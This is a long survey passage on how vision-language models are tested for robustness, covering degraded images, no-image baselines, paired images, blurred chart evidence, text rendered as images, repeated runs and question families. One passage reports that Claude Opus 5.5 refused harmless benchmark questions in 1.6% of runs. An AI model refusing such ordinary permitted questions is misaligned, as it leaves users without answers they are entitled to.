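The best evidence that training affects robustness comes from models with the same architecture. The reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL differ from the original only in their additional training, and they were easier to distract. Similarly, in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found that versions of the vision encoder CLIP trained to resist deliberate attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP on photographs of objects with misleading labels stuck to them. Training can evidently make a model more robust to one change and less robust to another.

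### Evidence from stronger models

None of these studies includes the models that led MMMU-Pro in late 2026. VLM-RobustBench's results for glass blur, noise and distortion come only from open-weight models with at most 30 billion parameters. The marker results include Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and the results for object size and position include GPT-4o, but much stronger models have since replaced all three.

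The evidence on distraction is somewhat more recent and suggests that models have improved. GPT-4o lost 7.5 points on Distract-Bench, while GPT-5 lost 3.6, or about 18 answers. GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones, so the same kind of error persists, though less often. On I-ScienceQA, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini never lost more than 2 points.

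The most recent commercial models in any of these tests are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on about 7,200 items like those a household robot might face, with difficulties such as glare, shadow, transparent objects, odd camera angles and clutter. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.8%, while the best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 58.1%.

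These scores don't show that the two models are fragile. Wu and colleagues give no results for them on undisturbed versions of the same scenes, so the items may be hard even without the disturbance. They also capped every answer at 64 tokens, which could have lowered the scores of models that normally reason before answering. The overall score also includes tasks that require marking a location in the picture. On multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, GPT-5.5 had the highest score of all 16 models, 80.3%.

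Wu and colleagues compared open-weight models on the same questions before and after editing the picture. Qwen3.6 fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, while the older Qwen3-VL fell from 51.0% to 35.5%. InternVL3.5 only fell from 10.0% to 9.9%, but that is because its score was already so low. Similarly, in VLM-RobustBench, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored much higher than the ordinary version on clean MMMU-Pro items (50.0% compared with 35.2%), but its largest loss was also greater (23.1 points compared with 9.0). If this pattern continues, the strongest models could lose more points than small ones, even if they remain more accurate on every altered picture.

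Some of the loss of accuracy in the robot scenes was probably avoidable. Wu and colleagues had one model identify the difficulty in each picture and an image editor correct it, for example by brightening a dark picture or zooming in on a small object. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B from 43.2% to 49.0% without retraining. Unless the editor happened to invent the right details, the original pictures must have contained the evidence needed for the additional correct answers.

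## Changes to the image that should change the answer

A VLM can often answer a question without using the image. If a model never used the image, its accuracy would be the same at every strength of blur, noise or distractors. Text-only tests rarely have this problem, because a model that ignores the question has nothing to answer. The closest equivalent is a reading test with questions that a model can answer without the passage.

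Stable scores on degraded images are evidence of robustness only if the model was using the images. To check this, an evaluator can remove the image or change it so that the original answer is wrong.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

Visual gain is a model's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it:

$$\text{VG} = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\varnothing}.$$

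Saxena and colleagues use it to define relative corruption error, which is the drop in accuracy $\Delta$ caused by a corruption as a share of the visual gain:

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{\Delta}{\text{VG}} \times 100\%.$$

At 100%, the model does no better with the corrupted image than with no image. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-4B with the corruption that did the most harm on each benchmark.

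| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with clean images | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy without images | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Visual gain | 48.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Worst drop | 26.3 points | 7.4 points |
| Relative corruption error | 55% | 104% |

Seeing the images raised the model's score on MMMU-Pro by only 7.1 points, and corrupting them erased that entire gain. On MMBench, the model still scored 22 points higher under the worst corruption than with no image. The drop in score alone is therefore misleading, because it makes the model look more than three times as robust on MMMU-Pro as on MMBench.

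The ratio is unreliable when the visual gain is small. Saxena and colleagues describe the two settings where this model exceeded 100% as "truly adversarial". But 7.1 points is about 38 of their 532 MMMU-Pro questions, and 7.4 points is only one or two more. If the measured visual gain were wrong by 3 points in either direction, the ratio would be between 51% and 58% on MMBench, but between 73% and 180% on MMMU-Pro.

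Averaged over all 133 settings, the model's relative corruption error on MMMU-Pro was −6.8%, so corrupting the images slightly improved its score. The improvement was 6.8% of a 7.1-point visual gain, which is about half a point, or two to three questions. It is safer to publish the drop and the visual gain side by side, and to leave out the ratio when the gain is small.

### How well models do without the image

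Models can do much better than chance without seeing the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro with and without its images.

| Model | Without images | With images | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 28.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 18.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 36.4 points |

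Across six benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. This figure includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that answered everything correctly with the image and guessed at random without it would keep 25% of its accuracy.

The no-image baseline also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues asked the questions as if the image were attached. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in five. They suspect that a model uses hidden patterns in a benchmark only when it answers as if there were an image. The model may also just answer more cautiously when told to guess. Either way, this prompt would have made the visual gain look larger, so papers that report a visual gain should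 include the prompt used for the baseline.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that at least one of the compared models can answer without the image. This left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. Some of the 75% removed may still require the image, because three models guessing blindly among four options would already remove 58%. After the filtering, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.1, by 68.2% to 67.1%, a lead of only about five questions.

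The filter also biases scores on the remaining questions. It keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so a model that gives the same answers with the image scores zero. On a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from guessing.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to each question with and without the image. A matching answer suggests that the model didn't need the image, but it may still have used it. For example, a model might guess without the photograph that four people are sitting in a waiting room, and also count four when it sees the photograph.

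### Pairs of images with different answers

An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by asking the same question about two similar images that have different answers. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had people rearrange a clip-art scene until the answer to a yes/no question flipped. A model that answers from the question alone gets about half of such items right but, as *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) points out, it never gets both scenes in a pair right.

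VQAv2 applies the same idea to photographs. Annotators looked through up to 24 similar photographs to find one that changed the answer to the question. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), which introduced the dataset, reports that an early model answered correctly for both photographs in 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer for both in 59.9%. Training on the paired data changed these figures to 17.7% and 49.4%. The usual VQAv2 score doesn't measure performance on pairs, because it counts every question separately.

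*NaturalBench* (2024) makes the pairing part of the score. Each group has two photographs and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each photograph. The researchers looked for photographs whose captions the models CLIP and BLIP-2 had mixed up, had ChatGPT write questions from the captions, and kept a question only if two people agreed on the answer. A model gets a point only if it answers both questions correctly for both photographs, which random guessing would do in 1 of 16 groups.

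The last column of the table shows how often all four answers would be right if errors were independent.

| | Single answers right | All four right | All four, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 14.8% | 22.5% |

Errors usually cluster on hard items, which raises the share of perfect groups above what it would be if errors were independent. GPT-4o and LLaVA fell below that level. This happens when a model gives the same answer for both photographs, because it then always gets one right and the other wrong.

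For each group, the researchers also adjusted how much more probable one answer had to be before the model chose it, so that the model gave each answer twice. GPT-4o's score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The adjustment makes the task easier, raising the score for random guessing from 1 in 16 to 1 in 6, and it requires knowing that the answers differ. But it shows that the photograph often shifted GPT-4o's probabilities in the right direction, though not far enough to overcome a bias toward one answer.

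A model can score low on *NaturalBench* even if it uses the images, because the photographs are harder to tell apart than most. They were included because two other models confused them.

### Familiar objects with an altered detail

A single image can also test whether a model responds to what is shown, if the image contradicts what the model expects. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test in which five models counted the legs in pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They were right 2.12% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was never right.

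If the models had just been bad at counting, they would probably have given the right number more often by chance. The researchers conclude that the models answered mostly from memory. Difficulty seeing the legs may also contribute, since results were slightly worse for birds, whose legs are thinner.

Photographs of ordinary animals can't separate the two causes, because a model can answer correctly that a dog has four legs without using the image. A better control would be similar-looking objects with no usual number, such as sticks leaning against a wall. A model that can count five sticks but not five legs is relying on the usual number of legs.

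### Missing evidence

Once the waiting-room photograph is too blurred to show who is sitting, the right answer is "cannot tell", and a model that still answers "four" is wrong.

Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, test this with SciFigBench, a set of 250 charts from scientific papers. They blurred one label or value in each chart and asked about it. When they blurred the label "Academic Funding" in one chart, GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that did not appear in the chart.

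When the rest of the chart didn't reveal the blurred content, Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 19%. GPT-5.2 expressed uncertainty in 8% of cases and made up an answer in 96%, so some of its responses evidently did both. Yet the two models were almost equally good at describing intact charts, scoring 90.2 and 91.6 out of 100.

A model could pass this part of the test by always saying that it can't tell, so SciFigBench also has blurred elements that the model can work out, such as a value it can read off the axis. When the models answered, Gemini was right 66% of the time for these elements and GPT-5.2 59%, while no model was right more than 14% of the time for the unrecoverable ones. These percentages don't show how often Gemini declined to answer when it could have worked out the value.

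When Yue and colleagues screened questions for MMMU-Pro, they instructed the text-only models to answer even if the models indicated that they needed the image. That instruction is sensible for finding out what a model can guess, but a test of missing evidence has to let the model decline to answer.

### Blurring only the relevant part

One recent result seems to show that models ignore the image on most benchmark questions. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used software to find the object mentioned in a question and blurred only that part of the image. The measure of the model's response is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities for the next token before the blur ($P$) and after it ($Q$):

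$$D = \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}.$$

$D$ is zero if nothing changes. Zhang classified an item as insensitive if $D$ was below 0.05. On a yes/no question, an item can still count as insensitive if the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 79%. Across six open-weight models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of items were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark.

The models did use the image. When Zhang blurred all of it in a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 items, the share of insensitive items fell from about 42% to 6%.

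Blurring an object also doesn't always remove the evidence. A blurred red bus is still recognisably a red bus, so a model that keeps its answer is being robust. Zhang argues that the blur was strong enough, because a simple classifier could tell blurred images from clean ones using the vision encoder's output. The classifier was right 72–79% of the time on 83 insensitive items, while the models' most probable token changed on only 2–11% of them. This shows that the blur affected the encoder's output, but not that it removed the evidence needed to answer. Asking people the same questions about the blurred images would show whether that evidence was still there.

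The highest shares mostly came from HallusionBench, which contains many charts and diagrams. Zhang acknowledges that blurring one region is less informative there.

If models were ignoring evidence they needed, they should make more errors on the insensitive items. Qwen3-VL-8B did so on POPE, which asks whether an object is present. Its error rate was 10.5% on the least sensitive fifth of the items and zero on the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests basic visual features, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% on the least sensitive fifth and 25% on the most sensitive. Different models tended to be insensitive on the same items (the average rank correlation was 0.40). This could be because the models ignore similar evidence, or because the blur leaves certain questions easy to answer.

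### The same content as text and as an image

Another way to make the image necessary is to put the question inside it, as MMMU-Pro does in its screenshot setting. A model then has to read the text in the image to know what is being asked, but it could still ignore the diagram beside that text.

Moving text into an image doesn't change the correct answer, so a model should score the same on both versions, but it usually doesn't. On MMMU-Pro's ten-option questions, GPT-4o lost about 4 points when the text moved into a screenshot. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, giving the question text separately raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on average, but Gemini 3 Pro gained only 1.8 points on questions that require the image. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found an average gap between the two versions of 15.2 points on questions with no other image and 10.5 points on questions with another image.

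These gaps could mean that the models misread the text, or that they read it correctly and then handled it differently. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, distinguished between these explanations by adding a two-step version, in which the model first transcribes the image and then solves the problem from its own transcript. The table shows some of their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ARC, a set of science questions.

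| Model and test | Text | Image | Transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B, GSM8K | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2, GSM8K | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Pixtral-12B, ARC | 84.6% | 61.8% | 39.3% |

Qwen3-VL could read the problems, since it solved nearly all of them from its own transcripts. But its responses averaged 617 characters when the problem came as text and 32 when it came as an image, so it was skipping the working on images. Sun and colleagues then trained it on its own written solutions, paired with the images, and left the vision encoder unchanged. Its score on images rose to 92.7%.

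A low score after transcription is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the problems directly from the image, so it could read them, and something must have gone wrong in the transcription step. The same may be true of Pixtral, or Pixtral may have misread the questions.

### Robustness or reading?

If people can easily read the image version, a model that fails it is not robust to that change, whatever the cause. But the cause determines which other failures to expect. A model that can't read the text will also fail on street signs and scanned forms. One that reads it but skips the working, as Qwen3-VL did, may only need a different instruction or more training. A benchmark can also report the transcribed score. A high score rules out a reading problem, but a low one can have other causes.

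Sun and colleagues found that changing the font of the text could shift accuracy by up to 38 points, and that handwriting reduced it the most. Two models they checked misread only 0.9–6.1% of handwritten words, and these errors did not predict wrong answers. For these models, sensitivity to handwriting seems to come more from a lack of robustness than from misreading.

On questions about scientific articles, the gap reversed, and all five models tested did better with images of the pages than with the text. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the text and 77.3% with the images. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because models have seen many PDF pages in training. A 25-point gain seems large for that explanation, and the text version may have left out information that the pages contain, such as their layout.

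A different test replaces words with pictures of what they mean. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,516 MMLU questions, using an average of 4.6 pictures per question. All 42 models scored lower with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points (19.6 on average). Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average and the others 25.5. The loss was much smaller when the images showed the written words instead, so most of the difficulty came from recognising what the pictures stood for.

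People also misidentify some of the pictures. Two annotators identified the intended concept in 92% and 89% of them, when guessing would have given 25%. If a person recognised 90% of the pictures and their errors were independent, they would recognise every picture in only about 62% of the questions. Some of the models' loss may therefore come from ambiguous pictures, in which case the change did not fully preserve the question.

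The size of the gap also seems to depend on how the benchmark turns text into images. *SEAM* is another benchmark that presents the same problems in both forms. Among the eight models tested on both benchmarks, those that scored well on one generally scored well on the other, but their gaps were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03).

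## Repeated runs and near-identical questions

The tests described so far all changed something in the prompt or the picture. But a model may also answer differently when given exactly the same prompt and picture again. And a model that always answers one question correctly may fail a near-identical question that needs the same skill but differs in, for example, a name, the order of its parts or the layout of the picture.

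### The same prompt twice

Some of this variation is deliberate, since any temperature above 0 makes the choice of tokens partly random. But Paruchuri and colleagues found that answers can vary even at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why, drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server usually processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The token probabilities for a prompt can therefore depend slightly on how many other requests are in its batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model writes, and that affects everything it writes afterwards. Models that reason at length before answering write more tokens, so their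 answers have more opportunities to diverge.

Scores can vary by several points when the same test is repeated. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same 43 home videos five times with the same request. Its accuracy averaged 73.0%, with 7 points between the best run and the worst. That gap is only three videos, but someone who ran the test once could have published either the best or the worst score. In three versions of the screening system, the share of videos judged correctly in all three runs was 8.5 to 11.6 points lower than the accuracy of a single run.

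Larger tests have steadier averages, which can hide changes in individual results between runs. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, and ran some of them twice on 278 tasks. GPT-5 mini, working only from images of the screen, completed 52.5% of the tasks in each run, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. About 24 tasks changed from success to failure, and about 24 from failure to success. An agent takes many steps, so it has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers one question.

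Hard questions leave more room for such changes. On *VIALS* (2026), a test of interpreting life-science images, the best pass@3 was around 40%, while no model's pass^3 reached 17%.

### Errors that come back

Many errors are systematic. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models three times on the same 300 images. The models had to follow a path through each image and return a sequence of eight colours. Agreement between runs on which images a model got right, measured by Cohen's κ (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance), ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. When a model failed an image in two runs, it gave the same wrong sequence both times in 42% to 74% of cases. Guessing would very rarely produce the same wrong sequence twice, because there are so many possible sequences.

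The models in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, which tended to give the usual number of legs for animals with an altered number, were even more consistent. Across all the paper's tasks, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave their most common answer in 93% of runs on average, but only 18% of their answers were right. Even with five tries, they gave at least one right answer on only 27% of questions. Taking the majority answer over repeated runs would mostly have reproduced their mistakes.

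Repeating a prompt therefore reveals only the errors that vary between runs. To find consistent errors without an answer key for every possible question, an evaluator needs related questions with known answers.

### Ten versions of a mathematics problem

A program can generate near-identical questions. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this in *DynaMath* for problems with pictures, as GSM-Symbolic did for text problems. They wrote 501 programs, each of which produces versions of one problem with different numbers, shapes, functions or colours, and calculates the correct answer. They tested 14 models on ten versions of each problem.

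GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the individual questions correctly, but it got all ten versions right for only 34.7% of the problems. For Qwen2-VL-72B, the figures were 55.1% and 28.3%. Zou and colleagues argue that chance can't explain the gap, since repeated answers matched the first one 94.1% of the time for GPT-4o and 98.9% for Qwen.

For GPT-4o, that argument is weaker than it looks, because small error rates add up over ten questions. Suppose a model either can solve a problem or can't, and makes random errors as often as its answers differed between repeated runs. GPT-4o would solve about 37% of the problems in all ten versions, close to its actual 34.7%, but Qwen would solve about 50%, far more than its actual 28.3%.

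Better evidence comes from problems that a model could solve in some versions but failed in others on every repetition. These made up 21.8% of the problems for GPT-4o and 29.9% for Qwen. One asks whether the V-shaped graph of $f(x) = |x - a|$ is differentiable at $x = 0$. It is, unless the corner is at 0. GPT-4o answered correctly when the corner was there, but in seven of eight other versions, it wrongly placed the corner at 0. This looks like the same fault as counting four legs on a five-legged dog, where the model answers for the familiar picture and misses the change.

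### How Google built Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, tests repeated runs and near-identical questions together. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variants. Of these prompts, 316 (79 families) include an image. The tasks are meant to be elementary, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

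The researchers built it in four steps:

1. They wrote seeds based on the kinds of mistakes that people had posted on social media. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries.
2. They wrote four variants of each seed and kept only variants that at least one of seven models had failed. This left 315 families.
3. They applied the human test described earlier, in which at least three of four people had to solve the seed, with nothing but pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. This left 251 families.
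4. They checked these families for ambiguous pictures, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task. They discarded 115 families and removed one variant from each of the rest.

The last step removed 46% of the families that had passed the human test. Writing four clear questions that test the same thing is evidently difficult.

Because at least one model had to fail each seed question, the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. But even questions that models rarely fail could pass this filter. With five models making four attempts each, a question that every model gets right 97% of the time would have a 46% chance of passing. And 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the questions were finished, so the researchers could not have chosen questions because those models failed them.

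People answered 90.8% of the seeds in the final benchmark correctly. This is probably a little too high, because the researchers had dropped the seeds on which people did badly. Across all 315 candidates, people answered 80.3% correctly. Reviewers attributed nearly all the human errors to carelessness and similar lapses, and very few to faulty questions.

Questions in the same family also differ more than "near-identical" suggests. In one published family, the seed question asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants ask for the colours of the third letters in a neon sign, of every vowel in a phrase, and of the second consonant of every word on a whiteboard. All four require reading coloured letters, but each has its own picture and answer, and finding the second consonant takes an extra step.

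### Sixteen right answers in a row

Each model answered every prompt six times without tools. The table shows some of the results, with every model at its highest reasoning setting. The last two columns give pass^4 scores for single prompts and for whole families (four runs at each of four prompts).

| Model | One run | Four runs at one prompt | All 16 runs in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
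| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models' scores span about 2 points on a single run and 12 points on families. With only 136 families, the family scores have margins of error of 4 to 6 points for these models, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is fairly reliable, but the order of the three models between them is not.

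GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied between runs. Its losses came mostly from about 11 prompts that it kept failing, spread over about ten families. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite varied much more. It solved 83.6% of the prompts at least once in four tries, but only 52.6% every time. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

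This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. Kelly and colleagues base it on the top 12 models having a 99.3% to 100% chance of at least one right answer among 16 runs in a family. But a model needs to answer only one of four different questions correctly, and only once, to meet that standard. If a model fails a prompt six times out of six, the simplest explanation is that it can't answer it.

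The family scores also don't show that the models are less reliable than people, because nobody measured how often one person answers all four prompts in a family correctly. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly and made errors independently, they would get all four right only 68% of the time, even without repeats.

A score that requires 16 right answers is also sensitive to small grading errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers. When Claude Fable 5.2 audited the ones marked wrong, it flagged 3% of them as possibly right, or about 0.3% of all runs. If a grader wrongly rejected 0.3% of answers at random, even a perfect model would score about 95% on families. The real effect is probably smaller, since such errors tend to recur on the same few prompts. The audit did not look for wrong answers the grader had accepted.

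Refusals count as errors too, and only Anthropic's models refused. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model shouldn't refuse harmless questions, which is reasonable from a user's point of view. But we can't tell from a refusal whether the model could count the mugs, so it helps that they also publish scores that count refusals, cut-off answers and technical errors as correct. With those scores, only three pairs of neighbouring models swap places in the ranking.

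### Text and images

The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. The gap between the two scores was 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. People did best on the vision seeds (84% of the candidates) and worst on the mathematical ones (76%), so the image questions were not harder for them.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the counting errors were near misses. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused miscounts.

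The 73% depends on the mix of questions, since 58% of the prompts have images. It also depends on the judgment of Claude Fable 5.2, which assigned a cause after reading one wrong answer for each model and prompt. When Gemini 4 Carbon did the same task, it chose the same cause in 84% of cases and got 72%, so the figure is at least not specific to one judge.

Most of the image prompts use pictures generated by Gemini. These can contain oddities that photographs don't, such as an object that merges into its neighbour, and a count may then have no clear answer. People's high accuracy on the vision seeds suggests that this was rare among the seeds. Google's models showed no sign of an advantage, since models from other companies got the highest scores on image families. It is not yet known whether the results carry over to ordinary photographs.

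### More time to reason

Nearly all the models could answer with different amounts of reasoning, so Kelly and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning makes them more consistent. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from the low setting (29 reasoning tokens on average) to the high one (6,616) raised its family score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks. The table compares Gemini 4 Carbon with four other models.

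| Model | Mathematical, low | Mathematical, highest | Vision, low | Vision, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% | 85.3% | 35.9% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% |

Like most models, Gemini 4 Carbon gained more on mathematical tasks than on vision tasks. The effect on vision ranged widely, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 gaining 20 points and Gemini 4 Hydrogen losing 14. There are only 51 vision families, so each is worth about 2 points and the smaller differences could easily be noise. The average gain across all 18 models was 28.5 points for following strict instructions and 1.9 points for counting objects.

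Gemini 3.6 Flash did much better on vision families with a little reasoning than with none, but more reasoning didn't help further. It scored 14.9% without reasoning, 30.5% with about 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 29.2% with about 3,500. This makes sense if the model has to work out what the question requires before looking at the picture. If it then misreads the picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts.

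Studies of average accuracy mostly agree. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a larger token budget generally helped on reasoning benchmarks, but made results no better or even worse on RealWorldQA, and often on HallusionBench. In *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), telling GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on vision-centred questions by only 1.1 points. It helped with deduction, but not with counting patterns or spotting differences between pictures.

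*PerceptionComp* (2026) seems to contradict them, because Gemini 2.5 Flash became steadily more accurate on its video questions as the model's token budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192. But these questions require the model to find several things in a video and combine them, which tests reasoning as well as sight. The extra tokens probably help with the combining.

### A fragile skill or one harder question?

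Models rarely failed all four prompts in a family, which they would tend to do if they lacked the skill. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt, and the model got the other three right in all six runs.

The earlier calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon showed that failures on sibling questions are only weakly linked. Its family score was 80.5%. It would have been 77.4% if the failures had been unrelated, and 93.8% if they had all fallen in the same families.

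Different models often failed the same sibling, which suggests that the failures aren't just fragility. If the models had the skill and small changes disrupted it unpredictably, different models should fail different siblings. In families that at least three models failed, the worst prompt received 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random sibling. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three prompts together had 11 in 324.

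That pattern suggests that some siblings are harder for models than others. As described earlier, seeds and variants are about equally hard on average across the 136 families, but the four prompts within a family can still differ in difficulty.

*ComplexityWorld* (2026) shows how much difficulty can change while the logic stays the same. It drew each of 60 planning and puzzle problems in three ways. A map-colouring problem, for instance, appeared as a map, a network of linked points and a table of neighbours. Qwen3.7-Plus solved 56.7% of the problems in the first form, 60.0% in the second and 95.0% in the third, which gives the relations between pairs of objects explicitly. For 41.7% of the problems, it solved all three forms. A model can't solve more problems in all three forms than in its worst one, so most of the gap between 95.0% and 41.7% comes from the first two forms being harder to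 read. The remaining 15 points, from 56.7% to 41.7%, are problems that it solved in its worst form but failed in at least one of the others. Those are better evidence of inconsistency, though some may be due to chance.

A prompt that is harder for most models may be no harder for people. If people find the variant that 15 models failed as easy as the others in its family, the models share a weakness and the benchmark has found a real lack of robustness. If people also fail it more often, either the question is harder or its reference answer is wrong, although the researchers checked that family by hand. Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the seeds, so the human results can't distinguish between these explanations for the variants, which make up the other three quarters of the prompts. Giving each variant to four people, as they did with the seeds, would take another 1,632 answers,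 only about 30% more than the 1,260 they had already collected.

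## Which kinds of variation a benchmark should cover, and what they cost

*Humanity's First Exam* does not test degraded images or different output formats. Every benchmark has to leave out some kinds of variation, because each one added requires more model calls and makes the results harder to interpret.

### Four tests for an axis

An axis is worth including if it passes four tests:

- The variation occurs in real use.
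- The evaluator knows the correct answer after the change.
- The change affects scores, rankings or individual answers more than noise does.
- No other axis in the benchmark already reveals the same failures.

The kinds of image variation that occur in real use depend on the application. Koddenbrock and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of six fields and had it choose suitable image corruptions from a fixed list. They repeated the request ten times for each field and kept the corruptions chosen in a majority of runs. GPT-4o chose brightness, contrast and rotation consistently across fields, but added clouds for satellite images and grid distortion for manufacturing. This method is quick and needs no labelled data, but it only shows which problems sound plausible. A sample of the images that users send would show how often each problem occurs.

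A fair variant must also have a known answer. This requirement usually limits a kind of variation to certain questions rather than ruling it out, as with mirrored photographs.

Whether a kind of variation reveals new failures is the hardest thing to establish. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) varied the politeness, structure and surface details, such as spacing, of text prompts. They chose these changes so that a model could be stable under one and unstable under another. The aim is sensible, but they measured how much the responses changed, not whether they were right, and used only 16 prompts from each of six datasets.

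An evaluator can check whether a new axis reveals new failures. Suppose a model answers every variant from the existing axes correctly for 70% of the items. Adding three variants from a new axis lowers this to 62%, while adding three more runs of the original prompt would lower it only to 69%. The new axis then reveals failures on about 7% of the items, beyond those found by the existing axes or expected from random variation between runs.

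The same check can reduce the number of settings to test within an axis. Saxena and colleagues found that the image changes that lowered models' MMBench scores by more than 10 points were largely the same for every model. A few of their 133 settings would probably have revealed most of these failures.

Repeated runs can't replace the other axes. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested Claude and GPT on only seven eye charts. Both gave highly consistent answers, but their accuracy differed by 20 points.

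### Negated questions and swapped images

*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 VLMs on seven datasets with 11 changes to the question or the image, some of which preserved the correct answer and some of which changed it. The most harmful changes were mostly those that changed the answer, such as negating the question.

Comparing these changes requires a correction for guessing, because "What is not red?" usually has more correct options than "What is red?". On MMBench, blind guessing is right 27% of the time on the original questions, and so about 73% of the time on the negated ones. A model that scores 80% on the originals and 85% on the negated versions would score 73% and 44% after the correction. Schmalfuss and colleagues also found that models scored higher on negated questions than on the originals before the correction, and lower after it.

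Some of the loss may come from clumsy English, since negated questions such as "Which animal has not longer fur?" might confuse people too. The models tested are also much weaker than current ones.

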